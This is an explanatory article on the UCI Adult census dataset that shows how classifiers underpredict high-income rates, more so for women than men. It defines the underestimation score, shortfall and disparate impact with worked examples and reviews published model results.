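# Predicted and observed high-income rates for women and men on the UCI Adult dataset

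## The Adult dataset and its prediction task

The Adult dataset is a table with one row for each of 48,842 people who took part in a US Census Bureau survey in March 1994. The columns give each person's age, education, job, marital status, sex and several other facts, and the last column records whether their income was above $50,000 a year. Machine learning researchers use the table to train and compare classifiers, which are programs that learn from labelled examples how to sort new cases into categories. On Adult, the classifier uses the other columns to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000.

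About 30% of the men in the Adult dataset and 11% of the women earn more than $50,000 a year. Most classifiers trained on the dataset underpredict these rates for both groups, and the shortfall is usually proportionally larger for women.

### What the records contain

Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi of the computer company Silicon Graphics prepared the Adult dataset and gave it to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public library of datasets, in April 1996. The rows come from the Current Population Survey. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, count the survey's trained interviewers and good documentation among Adult's strengths. Becker kept only people over 16 who worked and had some income.

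The UCI Machine Learning Repository's page for the dataset, *Adult* (1996), lists 14 features, the columns a classifier may use. Age, weekly working hours, occupation and education are obvious predictors of income. Education appears twice, as a category such as "Bachelors" and as a number from 1 to 16. Other columns record capital gains, capital losses, race, native country and type of employer. Sex has two values, and the marital status and "relationship" columns overlap with it. The relationship column includes the values Husband and Wife, so a classifier that never sees the sex column can still infer the sex of many married people. A feature that carries information about sex is a proxy for it. The remaining column, "fnlwgt", is a survey weight that researchers often drop.

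About 7% of the rows lack a value for employer type, occupation or native country. Many researchers delete those rows, as Le Quy, Roy and colleagues (2021) do in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning*, leaving 45,222. The deletion raises the share of high earners from 23.9% to 24.8%, so studies of Adult may start from slightly different figures.

According to the original documentation, reproduced in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*, the data was randomly split into a training file of 32,561 rows and a test file of 16,281. Researchers train a classifier on the first file and test it on the second, whose rows were not used in training. Some researchers pool the files and make their own split, which is another reason figures differ a little from study to study.

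### Who earns more than $50,000

Le Quy and colleagues count 32,650 men and 16,192 women in the full dataset. A notebook from *Machine learning course for VIVE* lists 11,687 people above the income threshold and 37,155 at or below it. This table shows the breakdown by sex and income, with percentages as shares of each column.

| Recorded income | Men | Women | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above $50,000 | 9,918 (30.4%) | 1,769 (10.9%) | 11,687 (23.9%) |
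| $50,000 or less | 22,732 (69.6%) | 14,423 (89.1%) | 37,155 (76.1%) |
| Total | 32,650 | 16,192 | 48,842 |

A group's observed rate is the share of its members whose recorded income is above $50,000. This rate is 30.4% for men and 10.9% for women. Women make up a third of the rows but only 15% of the high earners, because the dataset has half as many women as men and the women are about a third as likely as the men to have a high income.

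According to *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021), the training file contains 10,771 women, of whom 1,179 earn more than $50,000. A classifier trained on this file therefore has far fewer examples of high-earning women than of high-earning men, of whom there are 6,662.

### How Adult became a fairness benchmark

Becker and Kohavi's documentation presents the dataset as a test of accuracy. It gives the error rates of 16 algorithms and calls the problem a "Hard domain with a nice number of records." Researchers later used the dataset to study fairness, meaning whether a classifier treats groups of people differently. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found no fairness paper that used the dataset before one by Calders and colleagues in 2009, who chose it partly because it records attributes such as sex. In 2013 Zemel and colleagues used it to test a method that re-encodes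 each person's record so that group membership no longer affects the share of favourable predictions, while keeping as much of the other information as possible. Their method became a standard baseline, which gave researchers comparing new methods with it a reason to use Adult too.

Software then entrenched the use of Adult in fairness research. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, two packages for measuring and reducing differences between groups, both offer it as a standard example, and the tutorial in Fairlearn's *Get Started* opens by loading it. By 2021, Ding and colleagues had found more than 300 fairness papers that used the dataset. Fabris and colleagues reviewed 558 fairness articles from 2014 to June 2021 and found Adult in 118 of them. The next most common dataset, the COMPAS data on criminal reoffending, appeared in 81.

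Fabris and colleagues also think the task is contrived, since hardly anyone needs to guess a person's income from census answers. Adult is still the most used dataset in *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025), with 48 studies compared with 37 for the next. In *Bias Begins with Data* (2025), Simson, Fabris and colleagues complain that the field keeps returning to the same few benchmarks.

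*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) trains a simple classifier on Adult as a stand-in for software that screens job applicants, treating "high income" as "advance this candidate". On records held back from training, the classifier advanced 12.8% of people, while about 24% of people in the dataset are high earners. This shortfall is unusually large, and the classifier used unusually few inputs: education, hours, employer type, sex, race and whether the person was 40 or older. It did not use occupation or marital status.

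### From a record to a label

Take an invented record: a married woman with a bachelor's degree who manages an office and works 45 hours a week. Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers and the one Barach used, attaches a weight to each feature value, adds the weights up, and squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose training has produced a starting value of −3.9 and weights of 1.2 for the degree, 0.8 for the managerial job, 0.3 for the hours and 1.4 for being married. The sum is

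z = −3.9 + 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.3 + 1.4 = −0.2

and the score is

1 / (1 + e^(−z)) = 1 / (1 + e^0.2) ≈ 0.45.

The score is the model's estimate of a probability. Of 100 people with this record, it expects about 45 to earn more than $50,000.

The task requires a yes-or-no prediction, so the classifier compares the score with a decision threshold, usually 0.5. *Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) defines the predicted label as 1 if the estimated probability of a high income is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The woman's score of 0.45 therefore gives a prediction of low income at t = 0.5 but high income at t = 0.4.

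Other classifiers compute the score differently. A decision tree uses a series of yes-or-no questions (is this person married? is the education number above 12?) to sort each person into a leaf, a small group of training rows, and the score is the share of high earners in that leaf. A random forest averages many such trees. Gradient boosting adds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. All of these classifiers then use a threshold to turn the score into a label. A group's predicted rate is the share of its members whom the classifier labels as high earners, correctly or not.

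### Two kinds of error

Setting the labels beside the recorded incomes puts every person in one of four cells. Together the cells form the confusion matrix.

| | Classifier predicts high income | Classifier predicts low income |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded income above $50,000 | True positive (TP) | False negative (FN) |
| Recorded income $50,000 or less | False positive (FP) | True negative (TN) |

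The false negative rate is the share of actual high earners whom the classifier labels low earners, FN / (TP + FN). The false positive rate is the share of actual low earners whom it labels high earners, FP / (FP + TN). Adult has far fewer high earners than low earners, especially among women. One percentage point of the women's false negative rate is therefore about 18 people in the full dataset, and one point of their false positive rate is about 144.

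A classifier can become more accurate while its predicted high-income rate for women moves further from the observed rate. Suppose a hypothetical classifier misses 700 of the 1,769 high-earning women, a false negative rate of 40%, and wrongly labels 700 of the 14,423 low-earning women as high earners, a false positive rate of 5%. It labels 1,069 + 700 = 1,769 women as high earners, so its predicted rate equals the observed rate of 10.9%, although it misclassifies 1,400 women. If it still misses 700 high earners but wrongly labels only 200 low earners, its mistakes fall to 900 and its predicted rate drops to 7.8%.

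Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, trained a logistic regression, a decision tree, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on Adult, and all four were clearly more accurate on low earners than on high earners. This alone does not prove that the models predict too few high earners, because low earners are so numerous that a small false positive rate can offset a large false negative rate.

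Overall accuracy, the share of people a classifier labels correctly, is a poor guide to how closely its predicted high-income rates match the observed ones. A program that labeled everyone a low earner would be right about 76% of the people in Adult and 89% of the women, yet its predicted rate would be zero. Ding and colleagues report that a standard logistic regression is 85% accurate overall and 92.7% accurate on women. The figure for women is less than four points above the 89% from labeling them all low earners, so it is weak evidence that the model serves women better.

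### Regularization and underfitting

A flexible enough classifier can fit its training rows almost perfectly by learning chance patterns, such as three particular machine operators from Ohio having high incomes. This is called overfitting, and it results in a low error on the training file and a higher one on the test file. Regularization is any limit a modeller places on a model's complexity to stop it fitting noise. For a tree, the limit may be a maximum number of leaves. For logistic regression or a neural network, it is often a penalty on large weights, which pulls all the weights towards zero.

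A limit that is too tight causes the opposite problem, underfitting. An underfitted model is too simple to capture real patterns in the data, either because of its design or because of heavy regularization. Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Underestimation Bias and Underfitting in Machine Learning*, show both failures on data about criminal reoffending. They grew one decision tree with 30 leaves and another with more than 1,300. The large tree did well on its training records but worse than the small one on new records. They still call the small tree underfitted because it made many errors even on its training records. So an underfitted model can still be the more accurate choice for new records, and a modeller who tunes for accuracy alone has no reason to loosen the limit.

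### The puzzle

The training file gives the correct label for each of its 32,561 people, and a classifier can match the observed high-income rates for both men and women without labelling every individual correctly, as long as its false positives equal its false negatives within each group. In practice they seldom do. Classifiers regularly predict too few high earners, and the shortfall is proportionally larger for women. *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2023) discusses a fairly typical random forest that labelled 26% of men and 8% of women as high earners, about 15% fewer men and 25% fewer women than the observed numbers.

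## How to measure the gap between predicted and observed rates

Measuring underprediction means comparing how many people in a group the classifier labels as high earners with how many actually are. Studies differ in the records they use, the ratios they report and how much they round, and on Adult those choices can change the conclusion.

### The procedure

A researcher first chooses which rows to use for training and which for testing. In Adult's original split, the test file has 5,421 women, of whom 590 (10.9%) are high earners, and 10,860 men, of whom 3,256 (30.0%) are. These figures come from subtracting the training file's counts from the totals. Besse and colleagues instead used ten-fold cross-validation, dividing the rows into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

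Cleaning has to happen before counting, because steps such as deleting rows with missing values change the observed rates. Besse and colleagues also had to reconcile several spellings of the income label. A program that overlooked one spelling would count some high earners as low earners.

Next the researcher trains the classifier, using only the training rows to choose the features, the amount of regularization and the decision threshold. Keeping whichever settings do best on the test rows would, in effect, train the classifier on those rows too.

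The classifier then labels the test rows, and the researcher counts the predicted high earners of each sex. The researcher should count labels rather than average the scores, because an average can hide the gap. If 100 women each receive a score of 0.11, the average score matches an observed rate of 11%, but at a threshold of 0.5 the classifier labels none of them a high earner, so the predicted rate is zero. Finally, the researcher divides each group's predicted rate by its observed rate on the same test rows.

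### The underestimation score and the shortfall

Cunningham and Delany (2020), in *Algorithmic Bias and Regularisation in Machine Learning*, an earlier version of their paper on underfitting, call the result of this division the underestimation score. The size of the group cancels out, which leaves a ratio of two counts:

underestimation score = predicted rate / observed rate = (TP + FP) / (TP + FN)

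A score below 1 means the classifier labels too few people in the group as high earners, and a score above 1 means too many. The table below gives results for a made-up classifier on the Adult test file.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 350 | 2,106 |
| False negatives | 240 | 1,150 |
| False positives | 80 | 718 |
| Predicted high earners (TP + FP) | 430 | 2,824 |
| Actual high earners (TP + FN) | 590 | 3,256 |
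| Underestimation score | 0.73 | 0.87 |

Cunningham and Delany also compute the score for a whole dataset, which here is 3,254 / 3,846 = 0.85. This score is not much use for comparing the sexes, because men make up 85% of Adult's high earners. A classifier that matched the men's observed rate exactly and labelled no women as high earners would also score 0.85.

In *Systematic Bias in Sample Inference and its Effect on Machine Learning*, O'Neill and Costello use the shortfall, the missing share of the observed rate:

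shortfall = (observed rate − predicted rate) / observed rate = 1 − underestimation score

The made-up classifier has a shortfall of 27% for women and 13% for men. Later in their paper, they reverse the sign, so a 25% shortfall becomes −0.25. They also use "DI" for "distributional inference", while most fairness papers use it for disparate impact.

O'Neill and Costello interpret a larger shortfall as a higher probability that a high earner is labelled a low earner, but that probability is the false negative rate. The made-up classifier misses 240 of 590 high-earning women, a false negative rate of 41%, but its shortfall for women is only 27% because 80 false positives offset some of the misses.

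### How the two kinds of error set the predicted rate

Everyone whom a classifier labels a high earner is either a true positive or a false positive. The true positives are the high earners it does not miss, so as a share of the group they come to (1 − false negative rate) × observed rate. The false positives come from the low earners, so their share is false positive rate × (1 − observed rate). Adding the two gives

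predicted rate = (1 − false negative rate) × observed rate + false positive rate × (1 − observed rate)

For the women in the table, this is 0.593 × 10.9% + 0.017 × 89.1% ≈ 7.9%, which is 430 out of 5,421.

Subtracting the observed rate from both sides gives a second identity:

predicted rate − observed rate = (FP − FN) / number of people in the group

A classifier underpredicts a group's high-income rate exactly when its false negatives in that group outnumber its false positives. The size of the gap depends only on the difference between the two. If the predicted rate for women is 8% and the observed rate is 11%, false negatives exceed false positives by a number equal to 3% of the women, but the classifier could be making few mistakes or many.

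Dividing the second identity by the observed rate puts the shortfall in terms of the two error rates:

shortfall = false negative rate − false positive rate × (low earners / high earners)

Adult has 8.2 low-earning women for each high-earning woman, and 2.3 low-earning men for each high-earning man. In the predicted high-income rate, one percentage point of false positive rate therefore offsets 8.2 points of false negative rate for women and 2.3 points for men.

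Equal error rates would therefore not produce equal shortfalls. Suppose a classifier missed 40% of high earners and wrongly labelled 5% of low earners as high earners, in both sexes. Its predicted rate would be 11.0% for women, almost equal to the observed rate, and 21.7% for men, a shortfall of 29%. So a classifier with a larger shortfall for women, as is usual on Adult, must have a higher false negative rate for women than for men, a lower false positive rate, or both. The made-up classifier has both. It misses 41% of high-earning women and 35% of high-earning men, and wrongly labels 1.7% of low-earning women and 9.4% of low-earning men as high earners.

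### Comparing women with men

The underestimation score compares a group's predictions with its own labels, while other measures compare the two sexes. The simplest of these is the men's rate minus the women's, which Cunningham and Delany call the Calders–Verwer discrimination score when it is computed on predictions. Disparate impact is the women's rate divided by the men's. A researcher can compute either measure on the recorded labels or the predictions, so it is important to say which they used.

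The two measures can move in opposite directions. O'Neill and Costello's rounded figures for men and women, 26% and 8% predicted against 30% and 11% observed, show this:

| | Men | Women | Difference | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 30% | 11% | 19 points | 0.37 |
| Predicted rate | 26% | 8% | 18 points | 0.31 |
| Underestimation score | 0.87 | 0.73 | | 0.84 |
| Shortfall | 13% | 27% | | |

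The men's rate falls by four points and the women's by three. The difference between them therefore narrows by one point, which looks like a small improvement, while disparate impact worsens from 0.37 to 0.31 because the women's rate started much lower and falls by a larger proportion.

This conflict is common on Adult. The difference narrows when men lose more percentage points than women, and disparate impact worsens when women lose a larger fraction of their rate than men. Because the men's observed rate is 2.8 times the women's, both happen when the fraction women lose is between 1 and 2.8 times the fraction men lose. In the table it is about twice as large.

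Disparate impact and the underestimation score are linked. A group's predicted rate is its observed rate times its score, so dividing the women's predicted rate by the men's gives

predicted disparate impact = observed disparate impact × (women's score / men's score)

In the example, 0.37 × 0.84 = 0.31. Predicted disparate impact is below the observed value exactly when the women's score is below the men's. If a classifier underpredicts the rates for both sexes by the same proportion, predicted and observed disparate impact are equal.

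A lower ratio means a larger disparity, so the wording is easy to get wrong. Besse and colleagues write at one point that the disparate impacts of their predictions are higher than those of the original data, although the ratios they measured for sex were lower.

### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, a common benchmark for disparate impact, the disadvantaged group's rate should be at least 80% of the other group's. Besse and colleagues trace the rule to California's Fair Employment Practice Commission in 1971. It later became part of the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which help employers check whether their hiring methods discriminate.

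The rule's legal standing in the United States has weakened. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, the Justice Department concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they pressured employers to discriminate by race. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, then removed references to them from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has moved to rescind them. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. According to the National Law Review, the commission's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. These changes don't affect the use of the ratio as a statistic in machine learning research.

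In Adult's own labels, the women's high-income rate is 0.36 times the men's, far below the benchmark of 0.8. A classifier that reproduced both observed rates exactly would therefore fail the four-fifths rule, even though its underestimation score would be 1 for each sex. Blanzeisky and Cunningham (2021), in *Algorithmic Factors Influencing Bias in Machine Learning*, make the general point that a score of 1 shows only that the algorithm does not underestimate the group, and disparate impact may still be poor. To reach 0.8 while predicting the men's rate correctly, a classifier would have to label 24.3% of the women as high earners. That is about 3,900 women in the full dataset, where only 1,769 have a recorded income above $50,000.

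### Which measure suits which question

Someone using a classifier to estimate how many women in a population earn more than $50,000 needs the women's underestimation score. Only the total matters here, so false positives and false negatives that cancel out don't affect the estimate.

If the predictions decide who gets a loan or a job interview, predicted disparate impact shows how unequally the classifier distributes the benefit, but not where the inequality came from. Comparing predicted with observed disparate impact, or equivalently the women's score with the men's, shows how much the classifier adds to the inequality already in the labels. Besse and colleagues make this comparison, and argue that, at a minimum, a classifier's disparate impact should not be smaller than that of its training data.

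The false negative rate for women is the share of high-earning women whose applications the classifier turns down. Equality of odds, a fairness criterion that Besse and colleagues contrast with disparate impact, requires both error rates to be the same across groups. As the 40% and 5% example showed, a classifier can meet this criterion and still have very different shortfalls for women and men.

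Group totals do not guarantee that the right people receive the label. If a program picked 10.9% of the women at random and labelled them high earners, its underestimation score for women would be 1, but it would find only about one in nine of the high-earning women. For this reason, Cunningham and Delany treat the score as independent of accuracy. A study that reports the score should also report error rates.

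### Where the example's figures come from

The 26% and 8% figures are a convenient illustration, but their origin is unclear. O'Neill and Costello introduce them while discussing the 2021 published version of Cunningham and Delany's paper, and attribute them to a random forest. The earlier version describes random forests trained only on two much smaller datasets, about wholesale customers and students' knowledge. For Adult, it describes two gradient boosting models, one with 5 trees and one with 50.

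The numbers also leave it unclear where the 8% and 26% came from. In the earlier version, the 5-tree model predicts a high income for 6% of women, and the text gives no figure for the 50-tree model. The chart covers women and the whole dataset but has no separate bar for men. The 8% may be the 50-tree model's result, with the men's 26% calculated from the overall rate, or O'Neill and Costello may have trained their own random forest. The arithmetic above holds in either case, but the figures need checking before anyone cites them as a measured property of random forests.

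### Rounded percentages

O'Neill and Costello's paper also gives two values for the men's shortfall, 15% and 17%. Both appear to result from rounding. The paper's tables show each group as a share of the whole dataset, to two decimal places. High-earning men are 0.20 of the dataset by observed income and 0.17 by predicted income, a drop of 15%. Dividing these shares by the men's 0.67 of the dataset gives rates of 30% and 25%, a drop of 17%. The rates in the paper's text, 30% and 26%, would give a drop of 13%.

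Rounding distorts the women's figures more because they are smaller. In the same tables, high-earning women make up 0.04 of the dataset in the observed data and 0.03 in the predictions, which gives the 25% shortfall that the paper reports. But the rounded 0.03 could represent anything from 0.025 to 0.035, and the women's true observed share is 0.036, so the shortfall could be between 3% and 31%. The predicted rate of 8% given in the text is more informative. Compared with the unrounded observed rate of 10.9%, it implies a shortfall between 22% and 31%, while the men's predicted rate of 26% implies one between 13% and 16%. The women's shortfall is therefore larger regardless of how the predicted rates were rounded.

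Rounding also distorts ratios. Dividing 0.04 by 0.33, women's share of the dataset, gives an observed rate of 12%, while the counts give 10.9%. The rounded figures then give an observed disparate impact of 0.40 and a predicted disparate impact of 0.36. The true observed value is also 0.36, so a reader who compared it with the predicted value would conclude that the classifier had not changed the disparity.

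Even the published share of high earners in the whole dataset can be wrong. Cunningham and Delany, and later Blanzeisky and Cunningham, list it as 25% for the full 48,842 rows, but it is 23.9%. Publishing the four confusion matrix counts for each sex would avoid this problem by letting readers compute the rates themselves.

### Test predictions against training labels

Cunningham and Delany say a score below 1 indicates that the classifier predicts fewer good outcomes than the training data contains. Blanzeisky and Cunningham say, more precisely, that the definition depends on test data. Using the training data by mistake makes little difference on Adult's original split, where the men's observed rate is 30.6% in the training file and 30.0% in the test file. A predicted rate of 26.0% on the test file would score 0.85 against the training labels and 0.87 against the test labels.

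Comparing predictions with the training labels is a serious error when a researcher has altered the training file. Some remedies for underprediction add artificial high-earning women to it. Adding one for each of the 1,179 real ones raises the women's rate in the training file from 10.9% to 19.7%. If the retrained classifier then predicted 10.9% on the untouched test file, it would have removed the shortfall, but dividing by the training rate would give a ratio of 0.55.

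### Sampling error

Adult is a sample, and another sample of the same size would have given slightly different rates. For observed disparate impact by sex, Besse and colleagues report 0.3597, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3428 to 0.3765. They derive the interval with the delta method, which works out how much random variation in the underlying shares moves the final ratio. For disparate impact it comes down to

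standard error ≈ DI × √[(1 − women's rate) / high-earning women + (1 − men's rate) / high-earning men]

The full dataset's counts give a standard error of 0.0086, and the ratio plus or minus 1.96 standard errors reproduces their interval. Nearly nine-tenths of the variance comes from the women's term because only 1,769 women are high earners. As a check, Besse and colleagues recomputed the ratio on 1,000 bootstrap samples, each drawn at random from the rows with repeats allowed. In that test, the formula gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384 and the bootstrap gave 0.349 to 0.385, both slightly higher than the main interval.

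Besse and colleagues show why the interval matters with a German dataset on credit applications. Its disparate impact by applicants' origin is 0.77, which appears to fail the four-fifths rule, but the interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87, so the true ratio could be 0.8 or higher. In Adult, the disparate impact of the labels is clearly below 0.8. The uncertainty matters more when a study compares classifiers on the test file alone. That file has only 590 high-earning women, and the interval for observed disparate impact widens to 0.33–0.39.

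Underestimation scores need a different formula, because the predicted and observed counts come from the same people and tend to rise and fall together. With R for the score, the delta method gives

standard error ≈ √[FP + (1 − R)² × TP + R² × FN] / (TP + FN)

For the made-up classifier, the score for women is 0.73, with an interval of 0.68 to 0.78, and the score for men is 0.87, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.89. A single test on Adult is therefore enough to show that this classifier underpredicts the high-income rate more for women than for men, but it could not reliably distinguish two classifiers whose scores for women were 0.73 and 0.75. A bootstrap also works if it resamples whole rows, which keeps each person's label and prediction together.

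Neither formula accounts for variation from training, where a different split or random starting point produces a different classifier with a different score. Cross-validation gives some idea of this spread. In their experiments on artificial data, Blanzeisky and Cunningham repeated each run twenty times and reported the median.

### Accuracy as evidence

Accuracy is a poor guide to the shortfall because it depends on the sum of the two kinds of error, while the shortfall depends on the difference between them:

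accuracy = 1 − (FN + FP) / number of people in the group

shortfall = (FN − FP) / (TP + FN)

The made-up classifier is 94% accurate on women and 83% accurate on men, yet its shortfall is twice as large for women as for men. In the extreme case, a classifier that labels everyone a low earner is 89% accurate on women and 70% accurate on men, with a shortfall of 100% for both.

A model's accuracy limits the gap between its predicted and observed rates but doesn't determine the gap's size or direction. For example, Ding and colleagues report a logistic regression with 92.7% accuracy on women, which means it misclassifies 7.3% of them. The predicted high-income rate for women would be 67% below the observed rate if all the misclassified women were high earners, and 67% above it if they were all low earners.

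Balanced accuracy, which Blanzeisky and Cunningham used to tune their classifiers, is the average of the share of high earners and the share of low earners that a classifier labels correctly. The rule that labels every woman a low earner scores only 50%. But balanced accuracy cannot replace the underestimation score, because the made-up classifier has nearly the same balanced accuracy for women (79%) and men (78%).

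## What studies found for different models

Few studies of Adult report the predicted high-income rate for each sex. Most report accuracy, error rates or disparate impact, from which the predicted rates can sometimes be calculated. In most of those cases, logistic regression, random forests and gradient boosting label too few people as high earners, and the shortfall is larger for women than for men. The main exception is the single decision tree, which can label slightly too many.

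### Logistic regression, random forests and decision trees

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) report the fullest figures in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, a study of how much a classifier's predictions depend on which rows it is trained on. They used a version of Adult with 30,162 rows and no missing values, and split it into training and test sets in ten different ways. For each split, they drew 101 random resamples of the training rows, with replacement, and trained one model of each type on each resample, for a total of about a thousand models per type. The models did not see the sex column, and all used a decision threshold of 0.5.

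On average, the logistic regressions labelled 8.2% of women and 26.5% of men as high earners. The random forests labelled 9.8% and 29.8%, and the decision trees 12.1% and 32.4%.

The observed rates for the same test rows can be calculated from the models' errors. For the logistic regressions, false positives were 2.3% of all women and false negatives were 5.5%, so the predicted rate was 3.2 points below the observed rate, which must have been 11.4%. The same calculation gives an observed rate of 31.7% for men. The forests and trees give the same observed rates to within 0.1 points, so the published figures are consistent with one another. Both observed rates are slightly higher than in the full dataset, which includes the rows with missing values.

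The logistic regressions underpredicted the high-income rate by 28% for women and 16% for men, and the random forests by 14% and 6%. The decision trees overpredicted it by about 5% for women and 2% for men. The logistic regressions' predicted rates were very close to the 8% for women and 26% for men that O'Neill and Costello attribute to a random forest, while the random forests in this study came closer to the observed rates.

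The decision trees matched the observed rates best but were the least accurate. They misclassified 10.8% of women and 23.1% of men, compared with 7.8% and 19.1% for logistic regression. Of the women the trees labelled as high earners, 47% were low earners, against 28% for logistic regression.

In *From Data to Decision*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Mihalache (2024) trained the same three types of model on 30,146 rows, using the default settings of scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. The inputs included sex. On the test file, logistic regression was 84.7% accurate, the random forest 84.1% and the decision tree 81.1%. Their disparate impacts by sex ranged from 0.30 to 0.41. The observed high-income rates in the labels, 11.4% for women and 31.4% for men, give a disparate impact of 0.36.

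Mihalache concludes that all three models amplified the bias in the data. But at least one did not when measured by disparate impact, because its value of 0.41 is above the labels' 0.36. The decision tree is the most likely candidate, because the trees in Cooper and colleagues' study also have a disparate impact slightly above that of the labels, at 0.37.

By default, scikit-learn lets a decision tree keep splitting until it can't separate the training rows any further. Cooper and colleagues' trees were about as inaccurate as Mihalache's, so they were probably deep too. By contrast, Besse and colleagues limited their tree to a depth of five, so it applies at most five tests to each person, and its disparate impact by sex was lower than that of the labels.

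Cunningham and Delany found a similar divide on two much smaller datasets, of 403 students and 440 wholesale customers. They added an invented minority group to each and ran seven scikit-learn classifiers with near-default settings. The decision tree, random forest and gradient boosting did not underpredict the rarer outcome. The other four, including logistic regression and a neural network, did, and more so for the minority group. They warn against concluding that tree-based methods always avoid the problem, because scikit-learn offers several ways to restrict a tree's growth, any of which may cause underprediction again.

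### The errors behind the rates

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, report error rates by sex directly. They trained a random forest on 80% of the 32,561 rows in Adult's training file and tested it on the rest. They turned the categories into yes-or-no columns, giving 105 features, and left out the sex column. The classification threshold was 0.5.

The forest missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. It wrongly labelled 3.3% of low-earning women and 11.1% of low-earning men as high earners. Combining these with the observed rates in the training file gives the predicted rates:

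women: 0.552 × 10.9% + 0.033 × 89.1% ≈ 9.0%

men: 0.612 × 30.6% + 0.111 × 69.4% ≈ 26.4%

The predicted high-income rate falls short of the observed rate by 18% for women and 14% for men. This test set, with only about 236 high-earning women, is too small to establish such a small difference. Chen and colleagues give an interval of ±6.4 percentage points for the women's false negative rate. Applying their intervals to the shortfall gives a range of about 9% to 27% for women and about 10% to 17% for men.

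Cooper and colleagues' error figures for Adult need converting before they can be compared with the others here. They define false positive and false negative rates in the usual way, but their two figures add up to the total error rate (2.3% + 5.5% = 7.8% for women), which happens only if both are shares of everyone in the group. Dividing the false positive figure by the share of low earners in the group, and the false negative figure by the share of high earners, gives the usual rates.

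| Model | High-earning women missed | High-earning men missed | Low-earning women labelled high | Low-earning men labelled high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, Chen and colleagues | 45% | 39% | 3.3% | 11% |
| Random forest, Cooper and colleagues | 46% | 37% | 4.2% | 14% |
| Logistic regression, Cooper and colleagues | 48% | 38% | 2.6% | 10% |
| Decision tree, Cooper and colleagues | 44% | 35% | 6.4% | 17% |

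Converting the random forest's published "false negative rate" to a share of actual high earners reverses the comparison between women and men. The published rate is 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men, so the model seems to work better for high-earning women. But it misses 46% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men.

The models miss similar shares of high earners, 44% to 48% of high-earning women and 35% to 39% of high-earning men, but their false positives differ much more. The decision tree mislabels about two and a half times as many low-earning women as logistic regression does. Adult has so many low-earning women that these extra errors close the gap between the predicted and observed rates, although the tree finds only slightly more of the high-earning women than logistic regression does.

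Chen and colleagues also looked for groups in which women's and men's false negative rates differed most. Among executives and managers, who make up 12% of the sample, the forest missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other occupations, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of high-earning men. They suggest that the columns in Adult explain more of the variation in managers' pay among men than among women. If so, dividing managerial jobs into finer categories would help.

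### Splitting the error into noise, bias and variance

The same study breaks each sex's error rate into three parts. Imagine training one type of model on many different samples and letting the resulting models vote on each person. Noise is the error that even the best possible classifier would make with the available columns, since people with identical records can have different incomes. Bias is the error that arises where the vote differs from the best classifier's answer. Variance is the error that arises because individual models depart from the vote. For each group,

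error rate = noise + bias + variance

The gap between women's and men's error rates is the sum of the gaps in bias, variance and noise. For yes-or-no predictions, variance counts as negative wherever the majority vote of models trained on different samples differs from the best answer, because a model that disagrees with the vote there gives the best answer. A more flexible model reduces bias, more rows reduce variance, and only new columns reduce noise.

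On Adult, Chen and colleagues put bounds on the noise and tracked how the errors shrank with more data, but did not assign a number to each of the three parts of the error. One method, based on how well a person's nearest neighbours in the data predict that person's income, puts the noise between 10% and 19% for men and between 4% and 7% for women. The forest's total error works out at about 20% for men and 8% for women, so noise would account for between half and nearly all of it. A second method gives an upper limit of only 4% for men, which is below the first method's lower limit of 10%, so the size of the noise is uncertain. Every method they tried gave a higher upper limit for men than for women.

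To estimate the effect of more data, they trained models on growing numbers of rows and fitted a curve of the form

error = α × n^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of training rows and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 rows cut the gap between women's and men's false negative rates by 40%. With unlimited rows from the same survey, they estimate, a gap of about 4 points would remain, compared with 6 points in the full experiment. The gap in false positive rates would stay at about 8 points.

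These results only partly explain the shortfall. The noise estimates concern total error, which does not determine the shortfall. The learning curves are more directly relevant and suggest that collecting more of the same data would reduce the difference in missed high earners but not eliminate it.

### Gradient boosting and neural networks

Cunningham and Delany compared two gradient boosting models on Adult, one with 5 trees and one with 50. They trained on two-thirds of the rows and tested on the remaining third. The 5-tree model was 85% accurate and the 50-tree model 86%. Both predicted too few high earners overall and did worse for women, and the 5-tree model did worse than the 50-tree model.

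The 5-tree model labelled 6% of women as high earners, when 11% were, a shortfall of about 40% to 50% allowing for rounding. At that rate, it would label about 325 women in Adult's original test file as high earners, instead of 590. The chart has no bar for men, but readers can still work out which sex fared worse, because the score for the whole dataset is an average of the women's and men's scores, weighted by their numbers of high earners. If the women's score is below that average, the men's must be above it.

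The comparison covers only one run of each model. It does not include the 50-tree model's predicted rate for women, so readers cannot tell how much of the shortfall the extra 45 trees removed.

Besse and colleagues tested logistic regression, gradient boosting, the five-question decision tree and a neural network. They used default settings for logistic regression and gradient boosting. For the neural network, which had four fully connected layers, they tried several configurations and kept the best. Before training, they removed the survey weight and the columns that largely repeated others (relationship, native country and the education category). They also reduced race to two values and added a column for whether the person had children. They describe deleting missing data, but their disparate impact for the labels, 0.3597, matches the value calculated from all 48,842 rows.

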